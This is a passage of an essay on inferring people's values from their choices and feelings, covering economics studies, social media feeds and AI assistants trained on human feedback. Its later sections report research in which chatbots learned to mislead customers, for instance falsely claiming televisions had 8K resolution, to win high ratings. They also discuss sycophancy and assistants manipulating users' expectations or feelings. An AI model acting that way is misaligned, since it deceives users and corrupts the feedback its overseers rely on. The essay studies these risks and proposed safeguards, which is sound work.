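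Knowing that someone made a mistake does not always show what they value. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who predicts that she will give birth without an anaesthetic, and who would commit herself to that plan if she could. During labour, she chooses to have the anaesthetic. Her prediction was wrong, but the reason is unclear. She may have failed to imagine how bad the pain would be, in which case her later choice serves her better. Or she may have lacked the self-control to carry out a plan that she still valued, in which case it would have been better to hold her to it.

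Asking her a month later whether she regrets the anaesthetic would not settle the matter, because by then she is no longer in pain. If she underestimated the pain beforehand, she may underestimate it again when she looks back, and regret a choice that was right. Her regret supports the original plan only if we assume she remembers the pain accurately. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest looking for other behaviour that the two theories of error predict differently.

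### What choices can't show about a rational person

In the second paper, Kőszegi and Rabin also examine what economists could learn from choices if people never made mistakes. Suppose a person's happiness can depend on the menu she faces as well as the option she chooses from it. She always chooses the option that makes her happiest, and an economist knows what she would choose from every menu. Kőszegi and Rabin prove that her choices are consistent with any one of those menus being the best for her to face.

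The proof is to take any h that fits her choices, pick any menu, and add the same large number to her happiness with every option on it. The ranking within the menu stays the same, so she makes the same choices, but this menu now makes her happiest.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem depends on not knowing the planner. Here the economist knows the planner is perfect and still can't tell which situation is better for her. This gap is more like the earlier one about the weather, which nobody chooses.

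Economists usually close this gap by assuming that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on which other options were available. That is reasonable for most shopping but doubtful when other people are involved. In experiments, most people choose $11 for themselves and $25 for a stranger over $10 each. They may not be happier with the unequal result, though. They may dislike getting less than the stranger, but dislike denying the stranger $15 even more. They might have been happier with the equal split if someone else had imposed it.

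Offering people a choice between menus doesn't solve the problem, because a person who would feel guilty about taking the money may feel just as guilty about removing the option to leave it with the stranger. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* calls this the Non-Comparability Problem. When people care about the guilt, pride or responsibility involved in choosing, their own choices differ fundamentally from choices a planner makes for them.

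Reports of happiness can help here because they let an economist compare situations directly. The economist has to compare people who had different options, rather than people who chose differently from the same options. Married people may be happier than unmarried people, but this doesn't show that unmarried people should marry, because the two groups may want different things. Kőszegi and Rabin give a better example from Gruber and Mullainathan's research on smoking, in which people whose characteristics made them likely to smoke were happier in places with higher tobacco taxes.

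This is evidence that the taxes made such people better off, assuming that reports of happiness rise with well-being and that nothing else about those places explains the difference. But it doesn't show that smoking was a mistake. Smokers may overestimate how much they will enjoy the next cigarette, or they may know exactly how much they will enjoy it and find it even more unpleasant to refuse one they could easily afford. To decide between these explanations, we would need to know how happy a smoker would have been if she had refused a cigarette she smoked, which nobody can observe, however good the measure of happiness.

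Kőszegi and Rabin argue that economists often don't need to know whether people were irrational. If people are happier with a cigarette tax, a government can keep it without answering that question. This is right for a tax, but other policies depend on the answer. A leaflet about how little pleasure the next cigarette will bring could help smokers who overestimate that pleasure, but would do nothing for those who already know.

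### More sleep or a higher salary

These arguments leave open whether people try to choose what will make them happiest. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) tested this with 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 adults in a nationally representative telephone survey, and 633 students at Cornell University. The study used 13 scenarios with two options each, and no participant answered all of them. In one scenario, one job pays $80,000 a year and allows seven and a half hours of sleep a night, and the other pays $140,000 but allows six. Most participants said both which job they would choose and which they thought would give them a happier life.

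On average, the two answers agreed 83% of the time. The disagreements were mostly in one direction. In the scenario about sleep, 12% of the patients who answered both questions thought they would be happier with more sleep but would choose the money, while 1% gave the opposite pair of answers. Among the students who expected a difference in happiness, the figures were 23% and 1%.

The researchers found that in all seven scenarios offering a choice between more money and something else, such as time with friends or a shorter commute, more people chose the money than expected to be happier with it. When students chose between an apple and an orange, by contrast, only 5% of those who expected one to make them happier chose the other, with no clear pattern.

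Choices differed from predicted happiness most often in decisions that students had described as important in their own lives. Among those who expected a difference in happiness between following a passion and pursuing a more practical career, 35% thought the passion would make them happier but would choose the practical career, while only 3% did the reverse.

The students also predicted how each option would affect eleven other aspects of their lives. Their predicted happiness was by far the best single predictor of their choices and explained 38% of the variation. Adding the other eleven raised this to 41% overall, but from 24% to 37% in the career scenario. The aspects that added most across the scenarios were a sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status.

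Some of the disagreement came from the survey's design. The average gap between the share of people choosing an option and the share expecting to be happier with it was 7.4 percentage points when different people answered the two questions, and 10.8 points when the same people answered both. Answering two similar questions in a row may have encouraged some people to give different answers.

### Choosing badly or wanting something else

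Suppose a student says she would be happier as a musician but would choose to become an accountant. She may be choosing badly, or she may be choosing well because she values something besides her own happiness.

Mispredicting how she will feel can't explain her answers, though it often leads people to make bad choices. Benjamin and colleagues asked for predicted happiness instead of measuring happiness later, so she answered both questions with the same beliefs about the two careers. Even if she is wrong about life as a musician, she is turning down the career she expects to make her happier.

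She could still be making another kind of mistake. Christopher Hsee and colleagues have proposed that people choosing between options give too much weight to things they can count, such as a salary, and too little to how they will feel. Or she may have weak self-control. To test for this, Benjamin and colleagues also asked many participants which option they would want themselves to choose. In 28% of cases, this was not the option they expected to choose. When the researchers left these cases out, the other aspects of life still helped to predict choices.

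Social pressure could also make people choose an option they don't really prefer. In *Do People Seek to Maximize Happiness?*, an earlier version of the study, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2010) doubt that this explains the results, because such pressure would probably discourage people from choosing the money. That seems right for a choice between money and visiting family, but less so for the accountant, whose parents may have strong views about music as a career.

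When the researchers asked the students whether any such conflicts in their own answers were mistakes, only 7% said yes, but 23% thought they would regret them. So at least 16% expected to regret a choice that they didn't call a mistake. Under Armstrong's regret assumption, those choices count as errors, but the students seem to have thought they could regret a choice they would still make.

Benjamin and colleagues represent the second reading with a utility function U(H(X), X), where X is a list of things such as purpose and status, and H is happiness, which depends on them. If people wanted only happiness, purpose would affect their choices only by making them happier. In the data, purpose also predicted choices among people who expected the same happiness, which suggests they valued it separately from happiness. But a bias towards impressive careers could produce the same pattern for social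 status, so the result doesn't rule out the first reading. The researchers take no position on which question best reveals preferences.

The second reading creates a problem for emotional evidence even if people are sincere and the reaction model isn't reversed. A student could report her happiness accurately and still leave out part of her reward function, because she also values things that don't make her happier.

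### Three rules for a conflict

Economists and psychologists have proposed different rules for deciding what is best for a person when her choices conflict with her feelings. Each needs assumptions about the planner, the reaction model or both:

| Rule | What it assumes about the planner | What it assumes about the reaction model |
|---|---|---|
| Informed choices prevail | People choose well once they understand their options | Nothing, since feelings don't overrule an informed choice |
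| Experienced happiness prevails | Nothing, since people may choose as badly as you like | Feelings reflect everything that matters to a person |
| Neither prevails alone | Choices are reliable in some settings | Feelings are reliable in some settings |

In his behavioural welfare economics, Douglas Bernheim still judges people's welfare by their choices, but sets aside choices they made while misunderstanding their options. Under this rule, the woman's bets after three heads would not count, because she is wrong about the coin. The student's decision to become an accountant would count if she understands what both careers involve, even if she expects to be much happier as a musician.

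One difficulty for Bernheim's rule is that well-informed people also do things they regret. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, point to actions that people take in the heat of the moment, against their earlier intentions. A smoker may know as much about lung cancer as her doctor does and still regret smoking. A defender of the rule can reply that she also buys nicotine patches, so her choices conflict and don't establish what she prefers. Using her regret to settle the conflict would mean assuming that regret is the better guide. The reply is fair, but it doesn't help a government decide whether to tax her cigarettes.

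Daniel Kahneman proposed judging people's lives by "experienced utility", meaning how good or bad they feel from moment to moment. This revives Jeremy Bentham's idea that policy should aim at happiness. Kahneman objected that a standard based on choice can't show whether people choose well, because it assumes that they do. With his standard, an economist can say that the student will be worse off as an accountant, provided that musicians like her really do feel better. That conclusion depends entirely on the reaction model.

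That model may be wrong because people adapt emotionally to their circumstances, including severe illness. Loewenstein and Ubel asked patients with a colostomy (an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties into a bag) to imagine they had ten years to live. The median patient would have given up 18 months of that time to live the rest with normal bowel function. Yet the moods of people with serious chronic conditions are often close to those of healthy people, so preventing such conditions has little value if only mood counts.

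A defender of Kahneman's rule could reply that the patients overestimate how much happier they would be without the colostomy, so their answers are another example of a bad choice. This is possible, but patients who remember life before the operation have better grounds for comparison than most of us do when we choose a career. The defender could also reply that better measures of happiness would show a larger loss. Loewenstein and Ubel accept that existing measures have serious problems, but think even a perfect measure would leave out things such as meaning, or the ability to do something that one may never do.

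Benjamin and colleagues note that some people defend the rule on moral grounds instead, arguing that policy should maximise happiness whatever people prefer. On this view, the patients' answers are not an objection to the rule, but the rule is no longer a way to find out what the patients value.

Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that neither choice nor experience is enough by itself, and that policy evaluators will have to combine the two in a way that depends on the context. The weighted vote described earlier is one way to do this, but someone would have to estimate how accurate each one is in each setting.

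This flexibility is also the main weakness of their position. An official who dislikes smoking can appeal to smokers' regret, and one who dislikes idle musicians can appeal to the student's choice of accountancy, each claiming that the context favours the evidence they prefer. Officials would have less freedom to do this if they had to give their reasons for distrusting a choice or a feeling before seeing which option it supported. They might agree in advance to discount choices that people make during a craving and moods that have had years to adapt. The colostomy patients' willingness to give up 18 months would then count for more than their good moods, and a smoker's calmly expressed wish to quit would count for more than her choice to smoke when she craves a cigarette.

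## Feeds and assistants that ask users for a later judgement

A woman opens a video app at eleven at night and is still scrolling at one. She is much like the smoker, because she keeps choosing the next video but wishes in the morning that she had gone to sleep. But the app also uses what she does to adjust what it shows her the following night. If it treats her two hours as a sign of enjoyment, it will show her more of the same videos, but it may show her different ones if it asks her in the morning whether the time was well spent.

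### An impulsive self and a reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares the company behind such an app to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips because a guest has emptied it. The guest may love chips, or may hope the host will take the bowl away. The company in the paper's model wants only to make its users happy, but it fails because it infers what they want from how long they stay.

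Each user in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self. She watches videos one at a time, and each takes up time she could have spent on something else worth W. A video is worth v to her on average until she has had enough, and nothing after that. After each video, there is a probability q that she still wants another. There is also a probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the "moreishness" of the content, that the impulsive self takes over and she goes straight on to the next video without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to continue.

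On average she watches 1/(1 − q) videos that she wants and p/(1 − p) that she doesn't. The expected length of a session, T, and its expected value, S, are therefore

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p) and S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

Suppose, with invented figures, that v = 2 and W = 1. The company tries two changes to its feed:

| Feed | p | q | Videos watched (T) | Value to her (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
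| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds her interest longer | 0 | 0.875 | 8 | 8 |
| Hooks her more often | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |

Both changes lengthen her session from five videos to eight, but one makes it more valuable and the other less. A company that sees only the length of her sessions can't tell which change it has made. If it keeps hooking her more often until p reaches 5/6, she watches ten videos and gains nothing overall. Beyond that point her reflective self, which in the model foresees all this, stops opening the app, and the company's figures fall to zero after climbing steadily.

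A survey could distinguish the two new feeds. If she says that she wanted to watch five videos and the log shows eight, the three extra videos imply that p is 0.75. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against minimising unwanted viewing alone, because someone who never opens the app has none. Armstrong's regret-minimiser has the same problem. Moreish videos may also be better. If v = 2 + 0.8p, a feed with p = 0.5 makes her watch one unwanted video on average but raises the value of the session from 5 to 6.

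All these calculations count only what the videos are worth to the reflective self. Kleinberg and colleagues say openly that they treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones and the impulsive self as an obstacle to them. This is a normative assumption, and the woman's behaviour would look the same if it were false. Suppose she grew up believing that idle pleasure is shameful. The late videos are the best part of her day, but her reflective self condemns them and eventually deletes the app. Her sessions, survey answers and sudden departure would all fit the table, but the company would be wrong to conclude that the extra videos were bad for her.

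The best reason to side with the reflective self is that it considers the whole evening, while the impulsive self reacts only to the video that has just finished. This is a good reason when the two selves disagree because one knows less, but not when they know the same facts and want different things.

### Regret about using a phone

Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, studied this kind of regret in everyday life. They followed 17 Android users for a week. In a sample of phone sessions, software asked participants why they had opened each app, then took a screenshot every five seconds. At eight each evening, participants reviewed the screenshots and rated their agreement with the statement "I feel regret about this phone use session" from 1 to 7. They rated 3,946 sessions.

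Participants regretted sessions most when they had opened an app with no specific goal, next most when they had meant to browse social media, and least when they had wanted to get something done. The researchers then used a language model to classify 34,313 images from five social media apps. Participants regretted looking at recommended posts more than searching, sending messages or looking at posts from accounts they followed. They regretted reading comments about as much as looking at recommended posts. When people opened one of these apps to communicate with someone, they ended up doing something else more than 60% of the time, and they felt slightly more regret when they did.

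This is roughly what we would expect if an impulsive self often takes over. But the interviews suggest that the posts are only part of the explanation. One participant felt less regret about going on Facebook when she was taking a deliberate break than when she was avoiding another task. In the model, the neglected task raises W. A video with a value of 2 is a gain of 1 if the alternative was a television programme worth 1, and a loss of 1 if the alternative was an hour's work worth 3. A company that responds to her regret by replacing the videos may not address its cause.

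Guo and colleagues waited until the evening partly because regret involves comparing what happened with the alternatives, which takes some thought. They also cite Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec, who found that people regret their actions more in the short term and their failures to act more in the long term. An evening survey is therefore more likely to record regret about two hours of scrolling than about a phone call put off for years. A later survey might give the opposite impression, and it isn't obvious which timing is right.

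With 17 participants, the study can't show how common these regrets are among phone users. It also can't show that recommended posts cause regret, since people may look at more of them when they are already tired or avoiding something. Some people may also report regret because they have often heard that scrolling wastes time and think they ought to regret it.

### Feeds ranked by what people say they want

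A company could also ask people which posts they want to see. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared a ranking based on such answers with the one Twitter was using in February 2023. Twitter's algorithm predicted whether a user would engage with a post, for instance by replying or lingering on it for at least two minutes. For each of 806 users, the researchers collected the ten posts the algorithm put first and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. They showed each user these posts in random order and asked what emotions each post expressed, what emotions it caused, and whether the user wanted to see posts like it.

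Posts chosen by Twitter's algorithm made readers angrier than the most recent posts did, by 0.27 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings vary). They also made readers slightly more anxious, sadder and happier. Yet readers wanted to see such posts only a little more, by 0.06 standard deviations. When the posts were political, the algorithm's choices made readers angrier by 0.37 standard deviations, and readers wanted to see them less than the most recent ones, by 0.18. According to Twitter's own experiments, people spend more time on the site when the algorithm ranks the posts they see.

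A strong emotional reaction is therefore a poor sign that someone wants to see a post. This is a problem for Armstrong's idea that emotion marks what matters to us, or at least for any company that might apply it to a feed. A post that insults a reader's party may well touch on something she cares about, but that doesn't mean she wants to see more insults.

In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues reordered each user's twenty or so posts by stated preference. They scored a post 1 if the user wanted to see others like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user didn't want to see others like it, then made a new feed from the ten highest-scoring posts. These posts expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety than those Twitter selected, and they left readers happier. They were also less partisan, and fewer of them expressed political hostility.

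However, the feed became less partisan almost entirely by leaving out posts from the reader's political opponents. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side. Milli and colleagues suggest that people's preference for their own political side may be partly deliberate. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that people are more tolerant on reflection. The researchers also tried breaking ties in favour of posts without hostility, which greatly reduced hostile content without increasing exposure to the reader's own side. That may be a good policy, but it adds a social goal to users' preferences instead of measuring those preferences more accurately.

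The comparison has a more basic limit as evidence of what is good for users. A feed built from the posts people say they want will score well when it is judged by those same stated preferences. No participant used the new feed for a month and then looked back on it, so the study doesn't show whether they would have been glad of the change.

### Feedback after the consequences

A post affects people mostly while they are reading it, but bad advice can seem excellent until they act on it. This creates a problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method in which people rate an AI assistant's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that people who rate advice immediately are rating the outcome they expect, so an assistant can get a high rating by making them too optimistic.

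They tested this with a simulated shop. A customer needs a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chooses among three products. Only the chatbot can see the products' features. They measured usefulness on a scale from −1 to 1. A purchase that lacks the feature scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $1,500 when a suitable product was available for $1,000 scores 0.67.

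A larger language model played the customer, and its judgements of pairs of conversations were used in training. When it judged the conversations immediately, one chatbot's average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its usefulness fell to −0.71. The chatbot had learned to please customers by misleading them. For example, a chatbot trained this way claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

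In the researchers' alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the customer first decides what to buy. A language model then simulates the consequences, such as finding that the television lacks 8K resolution, and the judge sees them before giving feedback. With this method the average rating was only 0.41, but usefulness rose to 0.18. The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate. When the small model they were training also simulated the consequences, usefulness was still 0.12. This works because the simulator doesn't rely on the chatbot's claims, so a false claim can't make the simulated television better.

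The researchers then tried both kinds of chatbot on 200 people. Each person received a shopping requirement, talked to one of the chatbots, decided whether to buy something, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers next learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it. The averages were:

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
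|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, measured by returns | 64% | 23% |

Users were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots at first, although the honest one was far more useful. This is strong evidence that later feedback can correct a serious fault in immediate feedback, at least when the consequences are simple and soon become clear.

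### Information or feeling

This result gives little support to the idea that regret is evidence of values, because feeling played little part in it. The "regret rate" counts returned products, so it measures a choice. Between the two ratings, buyers learned a fact about their purchase. Someone who felt nothing could still lower his rating after learning that his television lacks 8K resolution.

The feedback used for training is even further from emotion, because it came from a language model that had neither bought nor needed a television. That feedback was still enough to produce the gain. Liang and colleagues also prove that as a simulation covers more of the future, a judge's comparisons come closer to those of someone who sees all of it. The proof assumes that the judge tends to prefer whatever is really better and makes only random errors, so it applies to missing information but does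 not address the reversed account of the judge.

The researchers also gave each buyer a goal, much as the taxi experiment gave students a stake in picking up passengers. This made usefulness easy to calculate, but it means the study shows how to serve a known goal, while an observer trying to discover a person's values doesn't know the goal in advance.

An experiment with armchairs could separate the effect of information from the effect of feeling. Suppose several hundred people buy a chair on an assistant's advice and use it for a month. They then write down what they learned, for instance that the seat is too deep or that the fabric catches on the cat's claws, and a camera records their faces as they describe the chair. Researchers train one assistant on buyers' ratings from the day of purchase, a second on judgements by people who have read the reports, and a third on judgements by people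 who have read the reports and seen the faces. If the third assistant gives no better advice than the second, the benefit of waiting comes from information. If it gives better advice, the faces show something about the buyers' tastes that the reports leave out.

The researchers would still have to define "better advice". They could check which chairs people buy when they next need one, assuming that experienced buyers choose well. They could not use the buyers' feelings as the standard, because that would give the third assistant an unfair advantage.

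### When a reaction becomes a reward

In most of the cases so far, an observer watches someone's emotional reactions without trying to change them. But an assistant trained on those reactions is rewarded for anything it does to improve them, even if it doesn't help the person.

People's feedback can change while their values stay the same, if their expectations change. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. Someone who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the short road, and someone who doubts it will prefer the long one, though both want to arrive safely. In a study with human raters, Dandekar and colleagues found that simple attempts to change raters' beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed the preferences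 the raters gave.

Later feedback doesn't remove this problem if people react to the difference between what they got and what they expected, as in the earlier formula r = v − m. Suppose an assistant can recommend one of two pairs of headphones, worth 7 and 5 to a customer. If it recommends the better pair and describes them accurately, her reaction is 7 − 7 = 0. If it recommends the worse pair and tells her to expect a 2, her reaction is 5 − 2 = 3. Training on her immediate rating rewards the assistant for overselling, and training on her later emotional reaction rewards it for underselling. Neither tactic works if she sets aside her disappointment or pleasant surprise and judges the headphones themselves. A considered judgement would be a better training signal here than an emotional reaction, even though both come after the event.

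An assistant may also change feelings more directly. Suppose the man who missed the 8:15 train tells his assistant about it. The assistant could find him a later train, or it could tell him that his mother won't mind and that he needed the rest. If the company trains the assistant on how he feels an hour later, both replies may earn a reward, and the reassurance could earn one even when there is no later train.

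Armstrong and Mindermann's example of the manipulative advertisement shows why this is hard to detect. The same purchase could reflect a change in what the person wants or a mistake the advertisement caused. In the video app example, the feed that hooks the woman more often reduces the value of her evening from 5 to 2. Her behaviour is the same whether or not her reward function has changed. If it hasn't, she has a regret of 3, in the technical sense, each evening, and in Armstrong and Mindermann's terms the feed has overridden her reward function. If she has come to value the extra videos, she has no such regret and the feed has only changed her taste.

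If the feed has affected only her planner, it is reasonable to judge from her feelings whether her values have changed, since she should regret the lost sleep if they haven't. But if the feed may also have taught her to feel fine about losing sleep, the absence of regret has two possible explanations. Either her values have changed and her reaction model is the same, or her values are the same and her reaction model has changed. Assuming that regret once pointed in the right direction doesn't tell us which is true. We must also assume that the system has left her reaction model alone, and training on emotional reactions favours systems that change it.

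The evidence that training on feedback produces such systems is so far better for false beliefs than for altered feelings. The chatbots in the simulated shop learned to deceive customers, and Liang and colleagues cite theoretical work by Lang and colleagues suggesting that deception can result when raters see only part of what an assistant does. Evidence about feelings is more indirect. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of conversations with users who had come to harm, in which chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of messages. Those users are not typical, and the figure doesn't show whether training on ratings caused the sycophancy. The paper also cites a study by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic systems made people more certain that they were right and less willing to resolve conflicts with others. If an assistant tells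 a man that he was right to stay at home, he may sincerely report that he has no regrets, even though his mother, who wasn't asked, may be worse off.

Ifländer and colleagues propose the name "affective safety" for the risks that AI systems pose because humans have emotional lives. They count an effect as harmful if it reduces someone's wellbeing or undermines their control over their own emotions, even if the person doesn't see it as harmful. They also describe "affective self-alienation", in which a person's feelings gradually come to reflect a system's influence instead of her own history of caring about things. Because emotions help determine what people notice, she may not notice what she has stopped caring about. If so, asking her later doesn't help, since the influence has already shaped the feelings she would consult.

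This danger is plausible, but the concept needs to distinguish harmful influence from ordinary change. Friends, novels and therapists also change how people feel, and a jealous man who becomes less jealous after months of talking to a chatbot may be better off. To say that the chatbot has alienated him from his own feelings, we must give his earlier feelings some authority over his present ones. Ifländer and colleagues compare the process to adaptive preferences, in which people come to want what their circumstances allow. The comparison is useful, but we still have to decide which preferences count.

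### Proposed safeguards

The most specific protection against false expectations is to stop an assistant from influencing the evidence about its own advice. Liang and colleagues do this by simulating consequences independently of what the assistant said. However, the judge also considers the conversation, so an assistant could still benefit from lowering expectations. They acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for complicated decisions with long-term effects. For example, a model that can predict whether a television meets a requirement may not be able to predict how a year of reassurance will affect a man's relationship with his mother.

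A company could also use later judgements to check a system without training on them directly. Because survey answers are much scarcer than records of behaviour, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find where longer use goes with greater satisfaction, and relying on behaviour only there. The system then gets no direct reward for a cheerful answer. But if the company keeps only the versions that do well in surveys, it may gradually select ones that improve survey answers without improving people's lives. This selection is weaker than direct training and probably takes longer to do damage.

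Interruptions can provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's mood. If the app inserts a suggested break and many people leave at once, Kleinberg and colleagues would take this as a sign that its videos are moreish. A break also gives the reflective self a chance to take over. They recognise that this interpretation depends on an assumption about how breaks affect people, because some may leave simply because the interruption annoys them.

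None of these measures is well suited to changes that build up slowly. Ifländer and colleagues argue that checking individual replies can't detect such changes, since every reply may be harmless by itself. They call for assessments of effects on relationships and identity over weeks or months. One possible assessment would compare users with similar people who had not used the system. If the users stopped regretting missed visits to their families and the others did not, the system probably caused the difference. The comparison could not show whether the users' values had changed or only their feelings, or whether the change was for the worse.

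People could instead record how they want to spend their time, before a system can influence them. The woman could decide on Sunday that she wants to be asleep by midnight, and the app could hold her to it all week. This protects her against a feed that wears down her regret. But it also commits her to a judgement she made with less experience, like that of the pregnant woman who planned to give birth without an anaesthetic before she knew how much it would hurt.
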